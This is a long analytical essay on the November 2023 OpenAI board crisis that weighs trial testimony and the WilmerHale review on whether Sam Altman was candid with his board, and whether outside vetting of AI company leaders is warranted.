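# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and the case for vetting AI leaders' candour

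## How did OpenAI's board remove Sam Altman, and why was he back within five days?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, is a leading frontier AI developer, meaning it builds some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, its co-founder and chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Almost the entire staff threatened to leave, and on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

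The episode often comes up in arguments over whether an outside authority should vet the people who run such companies. The board's charge against Altman concerned candour, which means telling an overseer what it needs to know, unasked and without misleading it. OpenAI relied on self-governance, meaning that its own structure and directors controlled its conduct without an outside regulator. Its founders had thought carefully about that structure, and on paper the board was an unusually strong overseer. The structure may have failed, or four people may have handled a dismissal badly. Which reading is right depends a good deal on how Altman's removal and return came about.

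### A board that investors could not outvote

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. As research costs rose, it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 that could take investors' money and pay them a return up to a fixed cap. The non-profit's board controlled both organisations. The directors' duty was to the mission, and its main beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors (Search Engine Journal, 2023). Any profit above the cap belonged to the non-profit. The board also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and the company's commercial deals with Microsoft did not cover AGI.

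Microsoft was by far OpenAI's largest backer. It had pledged as much as $13 billion and supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train and run its models, but it had no seat on the board.

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three were insiders: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and a fellow co-founder, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The outside directors held no shares in OpenAI, so they did not stand to gain from its growth. Four of the six votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive, and Altman had no block of founder's shares with which to prevent it. In a 2014 essay on boards, he had advised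 founders to keep enough control that investors could not fire them. At OpenAI, the directors held that power rather than the investors.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Much of the detail about these days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went before a jury in Oakland in spring 2026. In the lawsuit, Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit purpose. The exhibits included the document dismissing Altman, which also made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. According to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo (hereafter "the prior board") signed the document on Thursday 16 November.

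On **Friday 17 November**, the four called Altman to a video meeting at noon and left Brockman out of it. Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel ahead of a Formula One race. When Sutskever told him he was fired, Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine's retelling of the journalist Karen Hao's book on the company. In the public announcement that followed, OpenAI (2023) attributed the decision to a "deliberative review process", from which the directors had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They said this had hindered their oversight and that they had lost confidence in him as the company's leader. The announcement gave no example or further explanation.

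The directors also removed Brockman from the board but kept him as president. He learned of this from Sutskever in a second call and resigned the same day. O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, reported that OpenAI declined to say what the alleged lack of candour was about. Microsoft said it remained committed to Murati and her team.

On Saturday 18 November, OpenAI's investors, who had no formal power over the board, began pressing for Altman's return, and the directors opened talks with him. Three senior researchers had reportedly resigned by then, including Jakub Pachocki, who had led work on GPT-4. Sutskever confirmed in court that, after the dismissal, the remaining directors also met the rival developer Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a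 year gathering proof*, 2026). He was "not excited" by the idea, and nothing came of it.

On **Sunday 19 November**, Altman came back to the office wearing a visitor's badge. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, was working to reinstate him. The directors looked for someone else to run the company. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, reportedly turned them down, and Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, accepted after a few hours' thought. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleague who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary.

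Early on Monday 20 November, employees began signing a letter to the board. Lilian Weng, one of the signatories, wrote that the effort started after 1:30 a.m. and had more than 500 names within two hours. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said they might leave for Microsoft "imminently". They would stay if every director resigned, two new lead independent directors were appointed, and Altman and Brockman returned, according to the letter's text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed.

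On Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive, and Brockman came back with him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce whom the staff letter had suggested, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman did not get everything the staff had asked for. D'Angelo, one of the directors who had fired him, kept the third seat, neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat at that point, and Altman accepted an outside investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale later carried out.

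### Why the directors gave way

No legal rule forced the reversal. Some venture investors were exploring a lawsuit, but the one who spoke to reporters could not say what form it would take. The Irish Times reported that as late as Monday night the directors were ready to find out whether the staff really would quit. The vote of 16 November was still valid on Tuesday, but if the directors stood by it, they could now expect to govern a company that had lost much of its staff.

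On Friday the board could reasonably expect a rough week followed by a search for a successor, since it had an experienced insider in the job and a friendly statement from its main partner. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. In hindsight this looks naive, partly because OpenAI's staff were weeks away from a tender offer, in which outside investors buy shares directly from employees. Search Engine Journal's log of the weekend includes a report that the sale valued the company at about $86 billion, that it was due in December, and that Altman's dismissal had put it in jeopardy. Many employees could therefore lose a large payment because of a decision they had no part in, which gave them a direct interest in reversing it.

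It is harder to say how much that interest influenced them. In public, the signatories cited loyalty to Altman and Brockman, anger at the process and fear for the work. One of them, Reiichiro Nakano, wrote that he had signed while on a temporary work visa with a green card application pending, so signing was not the safe choice for him. The pending sale probably explains why so few people had reason to stay out of the dispute, but it does not show that the signatories' stated reasons were insincere.

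The board might have won some of these people over by explaining its reasons, but it gave almost no explanation. By Saturday an OpenAI executive had told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and described it as a breakdown in communication. On Sunday the directors issued a second statement that repeated the first in slightly stronger words, blaming Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board". On Monday Peter Welinder, a senior employee, concluded that "there's nothing there", because the outside directors had had three days to tell their story and had not done so. The letter's signatories also complained, according to PYMNTS, that the board had produced no evidence for its allegations. Altman testified in 2026 that the directors offered him little justification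 beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026).

Shear, the board's own appointee, said on taking the job that he had checked the board's reasoning and that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Yet even he threatened to resign during his two days in the job unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

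The directors had evidence in a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written at their request. But most of its screenshots came from Murati, whom they had just put in charge, and publishing it would have exposed her to a staff that wanted Altman back. That may be why they withheld it, but it can't be the only reason, because they could have described the pattern of behaviour it alleged without the screenshots. Employees had to decide whether to back a chief executive they knew without being told specifically what he was accused of.

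Microsoft's offer then strengthened the employees' threat to resign. Without it, leaving could have meant unemployment, the loss of a visa or starting again at a competitor. With it, they could keep the same colleagues and boss and do much the same work on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft also had certain rights to OpenAI's existing models, and had reportedly paid only a fraction of its latest $10 billion commitment. Nadella said openly that Microsoft would benefit whether Altman ran OpenAI or worked at Microsoft. He was right, so he could wait longer than the directors could.

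Nobody knows whether all 747 signatories would have resigned. They wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and adding a name at four in the morning, when most colleagues had already signed, was a weak commitment. But the threat was serious even if the directors doubted many of the signatories, because losing a few dozen of the right researchers would have crippled the company. Salesforce offered to match the pay of any researcher who resigned, and customers were approaching Anthropic and another developer, Cohere, in case OpenAI stopped functioning.

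The letter's signatories reported being told that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", and Sutskever has since confirmed under oath that Toner said something to that effect. The remark is defensible in principle, since a charity set up to make a technology safe might rather close than build it badly. After Sunday night, though, destroying OpenAI would not have stopped the work. Altman and his staff would have continued it inside a conventional corporation, answerable to shareholders, where the non-profit had no say. Even a director who thought Altman unfit and cared only about the mission now had a reason to take him back, because at OpenAI he would at least answer to the non-profit's board.

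### Why Sutskever and Murati signed

The two people whose complaints did most to prompt the dismissal both later demanded its reversal. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, but on Monday he wrote that he regretted his part in the board's actions and would do "everything I can to reunite the company" (Fortune, 2023).

In May 2026 Sutskever told the jury that he had signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. The Observer reports that he called the move a "Hail Mary". Two less flattering explanations are the growing pressure from colleagues that weekend and his stake in OpenAI, which he valued at about $7 billion by the time of the trial. He testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend. He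 also said that he had stayed off the internet for most of it and had not at first known of Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff, so he may have realised later than most how exposed the board was.

Murati's position was stranger because she was running the company when she turned against the board. In testimony that Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported, she affirmed that Altman had pitted executives against one another and undermined her. She said she nonetheless wanted him to stay, and that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart." She also said she had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation, but in texts to Altman between Sunday evening and Monday morning, which Field quotes, she wrote that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive.

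Toner's testimony was harsher. Murati had told the board that she would serve as interim chief executive only if it could "legitimize" the decision, and Toner thought Murati failed to see that she was the person best placed to do that. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The criticism has some merit, because if Murati had told the staff on Friday that she shared the board's concerns, they would have had a reason to hesitate, and from someone they trusted. But Toner was defending her own decision, and she and her colleagues had announced Murati's appointment without making sure of her support.

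Murati said at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart had she not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Her claim can't be tested, and she has a reputation to protect, but it fits what she was writing to Nadella at the time, when she worried about losing researchers to Google DeepMind and Musk. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports that she also said she should have pushed harder for information, a better transition plan and more transparency. She avoided a question about whether she still trusted Altman.

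Neither Murati nor Sutskever has taken back their complaints. Murati stood by her criticisms in her deposition, describing them as "completely management related", and Sutskever told the jury that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal". Altman told the same jury that he believes he is "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

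## What did "not consistently candid" refer to, and how strong is the evidence?

The prior board never published a list of what it meant by "not consistently candid", and Altman rejects the charge. Helen Toner gave details on a podcast in May 2024, as did Ilya Sutskever in a deposition in October 2025. In May 2026, the Oakland jury heard testimony about it from both of them, Mira Murati and Tasha McCauley.

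"Not consistently candid" can cover at least three failings. The first is making false statements. Murati says Altman falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had excused a new model from its safety review. The second is not volunteering information that overseers need, which former directors say happened with the launch of ChatGPT. The third is telling different people different things. Sutskever testified that Altman gave him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting accounts of how the company would be run.

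Each failing requires a different kind of proof. Showing that a statement was false requires knowing the truth, and showing that it was a lie also requires knowing what the speaker believed. An omission is easier to establish, since directors know what they weren't told, but it's a failing only if management owed them the information. Listeners can discover conflicting accounts by comparing what they heard, but the speaker may have changed his mind between conversations.

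### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner told *The TED AI Show*, according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). She repeated under oath that the board heard through social media and not from the company's leadership, Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a Business Insider account in which Toner first heard of the release because an OpenAI employee had asked another director whether the board knew about it. The two versions can both be true, though the podcast line is simpler than the testimony, and Altman did not tell her in either version.

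Shivon Zilis, then a board member, testified that the directors "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, but she and Toner agree on this point.

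OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about Toner's podcast remarks. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the directors who took over after the crisis, replied in The Economist that month. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a fair point about how the launch looked beforehand, and it explains why management might not have thought the board needed to be told, but it is not evidence that anyone told the board.

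### The Startup Fund and other financial interests

Altman, not OpenAI, legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invests in young AI businesses. Toner said on the podcast that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Field lists the fund among the subjects of Altman's alleged lies or omissions.

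When the ownership became public in early 2024, OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to get started, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. Control later passed to someone else. Nobody disputes the ownership, but it is still unclear what the directors knew and how much it mattered. Holding legal title for convenience is much less serious than hiding a source of profit, but the information would clearly have been useful to directors who relied on Altman having no financial interest.

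At trial, Altman said more generally that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and recused himself where appropriate, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, questioned him about his 2023 testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, in which he said he held no equity in OpenAI but didn't mention an indirect interest. Altman confirmed in court that he has one through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). His Senate answer was accurate if equity means shares held directly, but it left out something that a senator asking about his incentives would probably have wanted to know.

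A conflict of interest can exist without a failure of candour. Zilis said she was uneasy about a possible OpenAI deal with Helion Energy, a nuclear start-up in which Altman and Greg Brockman had invested. But they had disclosed those investments to the board, so she could object to the deal on its merits.

### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that was more favourable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. She says Altman then "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board. She also says the directors were already seriously discussing firing him, so in her account the episode confirmed their existing distrust.

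Toner did not take part in the conversations in which Altman allegedly lied, so she must have learned of them from colleagues. The Wall Street Journal reported a milder version, in which directors compared notes and concluded that Altman had left one of them with the misleading impression that another thought Toner should go. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker in December 2023 that he admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed, but denied trying to manipulate the board.

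Sutskever's testimony helps Altman somewhat. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave, and "at least at one point" supported it. Altman therefore had no need to invent a director who wanted her gone. The remaining claim is that he misreported one director's opinion to another, which depends on the exact words of private conversations. Toner also had a personal stake, since Altman was trying to remove her shortly before she voted to remove him.

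### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

Toner said on the podcast that on several occasions Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. But the best-described incident of this kind involves something he allegedly said to Murati, not to the board.

OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board, separate from its board of directors, that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through this board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Asked whether he had been telling her the truth, she answered "No." Sutskever's memo covers the same dispute, and lawyers at his deposition identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

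She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer, and found that what he was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". She called this "misalignment" between the two men. To be safe, she then made sure the model went through the review.

So Murati has direct knowledge of what Altman and Kwon each told her, but not of what Kwon had told Altman. If Kwon had never said anything resembling a clearance, Altman made it up. If Kwon had said something guarded, such as that the rules arguably didn't require a review, Altman may have exaggerated it into a clearance, which would be careless or self-serving but not quite an invention. Kwon might also have given the two of them different answers. His own account, or any message he sent to Altman at the time, would do much to settle this.

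Sutskever's memo does not supply the missing evidence. Every screenshot in its section on Altman's alleged lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion came from Murati, and Sutskever never spoke to Kwon about it. He testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but realised in hindsight that he had not known.

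Musk's lawyers went further than their own witness had. The day after the jury heard Murati, Molo questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's paid expert on non-profit governance. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to The Mendocino Voice, Schizer said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion is sensible, but it rested on Molo's assumptions, and Murati said the model did go through the review.

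Altman has given no detailed public answer to Murati's account, only the general denial he made on the stand. On a fair reading, Murati probably received an inaccurate account of the lawyers' position, but nobody outside the conversation between Altman and Kwon can tell whether it was a lie.

### A memo that rested mostly on one person

Sutskever opened his memo to the outside directors by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions of his removal, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

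Murati had supplied most of the screenshots, and some claims had passed through more than one person before reaching Sutskever. He alleged in the memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he did not check it with Lightcap. He also relied on Murati for the claim that Altman had played her off against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

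The memo named several people as witnesses or as worth talking to. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up with them, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so. When asked why he had not approached them himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether new facts had changed his view, he said no.

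Some of the memo's complaints are not about honesty. One is that Altman neither accepted nor rejected conditions set by Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother, who wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. That complaint is about indecision, and Sutskever thought Altman should have refused outright.

Sutskever knew some things first-hand, including what Altman had told him about Pachocki's role and his own. He was also an advocate, and before he acted he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". But he had little to gain financially from damaging OpenAI's chief executive. When he gave his deposition, he still held his stake in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

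At trial, Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy, according to DW. Seven independent accounts would be powerful evidence, but those of Toner, Sutskever and Murati overlap too much for each to count as separate confirmation. Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, and Sutskever's written case drew largely on Murati's.

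Some of the evidence does not depend on Murati. The directors knew first-hand that they had missed the launch of ChatGPT. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation also drew on notes by Dario Amodei. Amodei left OpenAI years before the memo, so his notes are probably independent of Murati's screenshots, but he now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors.

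### What the witnesses told the jury

Ortutay and O'Brien report that Toner told the jury the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", that concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. She had explained on the podcast that the board took so long to act because Altman had an innocuous-sounding explanation for each incident, and that the four directors concluded only after years of such explanations that they couldn't believe what he told them.

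McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers. She spoke of "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behaviour, and said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty. Her testimony that she had come to doubt what Altman told the board is first-hand, but she was relaying other people's accounts of the culture.

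Murati was the most specific and least sweeping of the four. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "Not always" when asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023. She was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said the issue for her was "Sam creating chaos", not safety.

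That fits what she wrote at the time. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman, she complained of constant panic, shifting priorities and criticism that reached her through other people. She also wrote that he often told her two conflicting things at once: that a person or team was failing, and that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. The passages that Field quotes describe a disorderly manager and do not accuse him of lying. They matter because Murati wrote them more than a year before the dismissal, before she had a lawsuit to think about or a company of her own.

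Altman took the stand on 12 May. Molo asked whether he was trustworthy, and he said he believed so. Asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (Ruwitch, 2026, *Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had sworn that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. He would not accept that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

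"Miscommunication" could explain the conflicting accounts and perhaps the GPT-4 Turbo incident. It is a weaker explanation for the ChatGPT complaint, which is that there was no communication. Candour is a higher standard than honesty, so a chief executive can fall short of it without intending to deceive.

Musk's lawyers had every reason to dwell on the most damaging answers. Musk owned a competing developer, xAI, and wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo OpenAI's for-profit conversion and order the payment of up to $150 billion to its non-profit arm. Several witnesses had interests too: Murati and Sutskever run rival companies, and Toner and McCauley were defending the decision that led to the loss of their board seats. But the board made its accusation in November 2023, before Musk sued, and Murati and Sutskever both backed Altman's return at the time. Musk's motives are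 a reason to be wary of how his lawyers framed the testimony, but they don't show that the witnesses made it up.

### Why the verdict does not settle the matter

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The finding established only that Musk had missed the deadline, though OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said it confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

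The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the verdict form covered the statute of limitations and that the jurors never reached the allegations themselves. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates for the three counts as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. All three dates fall before ChatGPT's launch and more than a year before the board dismissed Altman. The jurors could therefore reach their verdict without deciding whether they believed Altman or Murati.

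A ruling on the merits might not have helped much either, because the claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which concern what OpenAI's founders owed to the charity and whether they profited improperly. Altman's dealings with his directors in 2023 were part of the background and a way to attack his credibility.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested he would struggle, because the date his time to sue ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Even a successful appeal on the deadline would only reopen Musk's claims about the charity.

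### Grading the evidence

Some of the evidence is documented or admitted. Altman was the legal owner of the Startup Fund, and he has an indirect interest in OpenAI. Murati complained in writing in 2022 about his conflicting messages. Sutskever's memo is also on record, but it proves only what he believed, not that he was right. The board's ignorance of the ChatGPT launch is almost as well established, because two former directors have sworn to it and OpenAI's public answer played down the launch without contradicting them.

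The **sworn but disputed** evidence consists of Murati's account of the GPT-4 Turbo conversation, her statement that Altman was not always candid with her, and Toner's and McCauley's testimony about a pattern of dishonesty. Murati's account is the strongest of these because she checked it at the time with the person who could confirm or deny it. Altman's denial is also sworn, but it is general.

The Y Combinator allegation is hearsay, since it reached the board third-hand. The story about Daniela Amodei and the reports of a culture of lying are also hearsay, as is Toner's claim about what Altman told other directors, at least when it comes from her.

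The evidence supports the prior board's public wording better than Sutskever's. To say that Altman was "not consistently candid", the directors needed to show that he repeatedly left them without information they required, and there is decent evidence of that. Sutskever's phrase, "a consistent pattern of lying", requires several deliberate falsehoods, but the public evidence contains only one well-described possible lie, which Altman allegedly told to a colleague, not to the board.

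## Can a company's own board and hired investigators check its chief executive's honesty?

The outside investigation that Altman accepted in November 2023 was the first real chance to test the board's accusation. On 8 December, the Special Committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers had interviewed several firms before choosing WilmerHale's Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023).

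Over the next three months WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the prior board, its advisers and OpenAI executives. It could not compel anyone to testify, but with that much access it was better placed than any outsider to find out, for example, what Jason Kwon had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete, that the board had "full confidence" in Altman and Greg Brockman, and that Altman would rejoin the board. It published a few-paragraph summary of the findings.

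### A review without a written report

WilmerHale probably did not produce a written report, although O'Brien and Hadero, covering the announcement for the Associated Press, wrote that OpenAI had not released the full report. The journalist Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, says in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* (April 2026) that he and his co-author confirmed that WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings. OpenAI's summary fits this account, since it mentions briefings and findings but no report.

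Farrow says that many legal experts found this extraordinary, and he contrasts it with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. The comparison is a little unfair, because both companies were bankrupt by the time those reports came out and had little left to protect. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* that boards like to use law firms because attorney-client privilege protects what the lawyers find, and that publishing the findings is generally not in a company's interest. So OpenAI may have had a routine reason for putting nothing in writing, but as a result, nobody outside a small group can compare the summary with what WilmerHale found.

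Accounts differ on how small that group is. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who later joined the board had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow this was a lie, though Farrow allows that Altman may have been misinformed. If Farrow's source is right, some of the directors who now oversee Altman have never heard what the investigators concluded about him.

### What the published findings leave out

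Three findings in the summary do not show whether Altman was candid, though people tend to quote them as verdicts on him or on the directors who fired him.

WilmerHale concluded that the prior board's public statement "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. This counts against the theory that the directors used "not consistently candid" as cover for another motive, such as a quarrel over safety or money, but the finding would also be true if they had sincerely misjudged Altman.

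WilmerHale also found that the directors acted within their "broad discretion". That settles whether they were entitled to dismiss Altman, which hardly anyone disputed, but not whether they used their discretion well.

The statement that has helped Altman most is that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Much conduct justifies dismissing a chief executive without requiring it, though Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took the statement to mean that the board should not have fired him. Altman's conduct could fall into this middle category if he repeatedly withheld information from directors, but so could that of a chief executive who was merely disorganised.

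The summary attributes the dismissal to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust", which doesn't establish whether Altman was dishonest either. Directors can lose trust in someone because he misled them or because they became too suspicious, and as Gerut points out, OpenAI did not explain what caused the loss of trust. WilmerHale did hear the accusation. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley said on the day of the announcement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable, but OpenAI published no finding on whether any deception had taken place.

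According to the summary, the decision also did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Toner later said, however, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Both statements can be true if she was worried about the accuracy of what he told the board rather than the danger of any particular product, but someone who read only the summary would not know that safety processes had come up.

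WilmerHale's criticism of the directors is more informative. The firm found that they had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without giving Altman an opportunity to respond. This is consistent with Ilya Sutskever's admission that he had not checked his memo with several of the people it named. The prior board therefore published its charge before properly establishing it, which is a reason to give its conclusion less weight but is not evidence that Altman had been candid. The directors had reasons for secrecy beforehand, but they could have put the allegations to him at Friday's video meeting before making the decision final.

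Altman told reporters in March 2024 that he was pleased the matter was over, and he apologised for a dispute with a former director, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care". He was firmer on the stand in 2026, where he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). He also said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings".

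Farrow describes Taylor and Summers, the two directors who oversaw the review and received its findings, as people Altman had helped install. The prior board formally appointed them, but did so while negotiating over Altman's return. Taylor also had a start-up, Sierra, whose chatbots relied partly on OpenAI's technology. None of this shows that either director treated Altman leniently. Still, a finding against Altman would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end. They also decided how much of the review the public would see, and readers can't tell from the summary they published whether they were honest or compromised.

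### The argument against self-governance

On 26 May 2024, Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, drew a general lesson in The Economist. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. If any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely and ethically, it was OpenAI, which had a non-profit in charge and a board whose mandate was to protect the mission.
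2. At OpenAI, self-governance did not work.
3. So self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.
4. So governments must start building effective regulation now.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine on 30 May. They rejected their predecessors' account and relied heavily on the WilmerHale review, which they said had considered Toner's and McCauley's evidence. They added that they had found Altman forthcoming during six months of almost daily contact with the company.

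That last remark is the only part of the reply that bears directly on his candour, and it carries some weight because Taylor and Summers observed him at first hand. But directors will usually find a chief executive forthcoming if they don't know what they haven't been told, and the previous board took years to reach the opposite view. The review supports the reply only as far as WilmerHale's findings go, and the published findings did not clear Altman of misleading anyone.

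The reply leaves the Economist argument largely untouched, since the new directors could be right about Altman even if self-governance is unreliable. But the argument has weaknesses. Putting the mission above profit weakened OpenAI's board in one respect, although the argument's first step treats it as the reason the company's structure was the strongest available. Directors of an ordinary company who dismiss a dishonest chief executive can tell investors that the decision protects their money, and investors may well back them. OpenAI's directors owed their duty to humanity, which could not support them by voting shares or threatening to resign. If they lost partly because they had no powerful allies, a more conventional board might do better at removing a chief executive who misled it, even if it cared less about safety.

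The step from 2 to 3 also needs care. Profit incentives strongly influenced what happened after the dismissal, but it is disputed whether the board failed because of them or because of its own mistakes. Toner and McCauley have an obvious interest in blaming the incentives, since that makes their own mistakes matter less.

Even if every step holds, the argument only shows a need for regulation in general. Its premises are about profit incentives, not anyone's character, so they support rules for companies at least as well as they support vetting the people who run them. To justify a fitness test for chief executives, the argument also needs the premise that a leader's honesty matters enough, and boards are bad enough at judging it, that someone else should judge it.

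### Would any board have lost?

One argument that a board can't reliably check its chief executive's honesty is that directors are part-time and learn most of what they know from the person they are supposed to supervise. Toner testified that OpenAI's directors were routinely left uninformed about major developments, Daily Journal reported. Another is that dismissing a chief executive could threaten the company's survival, because the board can't make employees stay or investors keep funding it. At OpenAI, both groups wanted Altman in charge.

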